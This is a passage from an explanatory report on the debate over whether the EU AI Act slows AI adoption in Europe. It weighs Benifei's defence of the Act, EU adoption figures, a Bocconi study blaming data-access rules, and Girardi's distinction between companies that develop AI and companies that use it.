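Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, rejects the claim that it blocks innovation. He argues that people notice the two or three companies that became very successful without rules and overlook the people harmed by badly designed algorithms, such as benefit claimants and students. He expects people to trust AI more if it has to meet safety rules, as household appliances do. In *La costruzione dell'AI Act* (2025), he calls legal certainty a condition for lasting adoption. He is defending his own work and gives no figures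 showing that the rules increase adoption. He agrees that start-ups also need investment and public-private partnerships. The postponement of the high-risk duties revived the argument in June 2026, when La Repubblica featured him in *Se l'Europa insegue Usa e Cina non è colpa dell'AI Act* ("If Europe trails the US and China, it is not the AI Act's fault").

Draghi's report put the share of EU companies using AI at 11%, while Meissner's more recent figure, from the EU's statistics office, is about 20%. If the two are comparable, use of AI nearly doubled as the Act began to take effect. The Act therefore probably hasn't stopped companies from adopting AI, but adoption might have grown faster without it.

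A study by Roberta Pisani and Carmelo Cennamo, summarised in SDA Bocconi's *Too much AI regulation?*, identifies access to data as the main limit on AI adoption. Pisani and Cennamo blame poor coordination between the AI Act, the EU's privacy law and its laws on data sharing. For example, a hospital that wants to train a diagnostic model on old patient records has to find out whether the patients' consent covers this use, and the rules on consent differ between countries and sectors. Its records may also be incompatible with those of other hospitals, and sharing them carries a legal risk for an uncertain benefit.

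Google, which would gain from easier access to data, supported the study. The study draws on existing research and case studies, which can show how the rules hinder AI use but not how much use they prevent. Its account is consistent with the example of the healthcare start-up that abandoned a project because hospitals could not share data.

Some of this disagreement comes from grouping companies that build AI with companies that use it. Capital and computing power matter most to a developer such as Mistral. A furniture maker that wants to automate its orders can buy a finished model, so it is more likely to need skilled staff and clear rules.

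In her Chamber slides, Girardi treated European AI developers separately from companies that use AI. For developers, she asked for money, data, computing power, talent and partnerships, which puts her close to Csernatoni and to Benifei's call for investment. For companies that use AI, she pointed to a lack of skills, whereas Meissner stresses legal confusion. The survey figures she showed in Madrid suggest that start-ups feared the Act, which brings her somewhat nearer to Meissner's view. But she did not write in either deck that regulation had caused Europe's lag, and every failing she listed for Italy was something Italian governments had not done.
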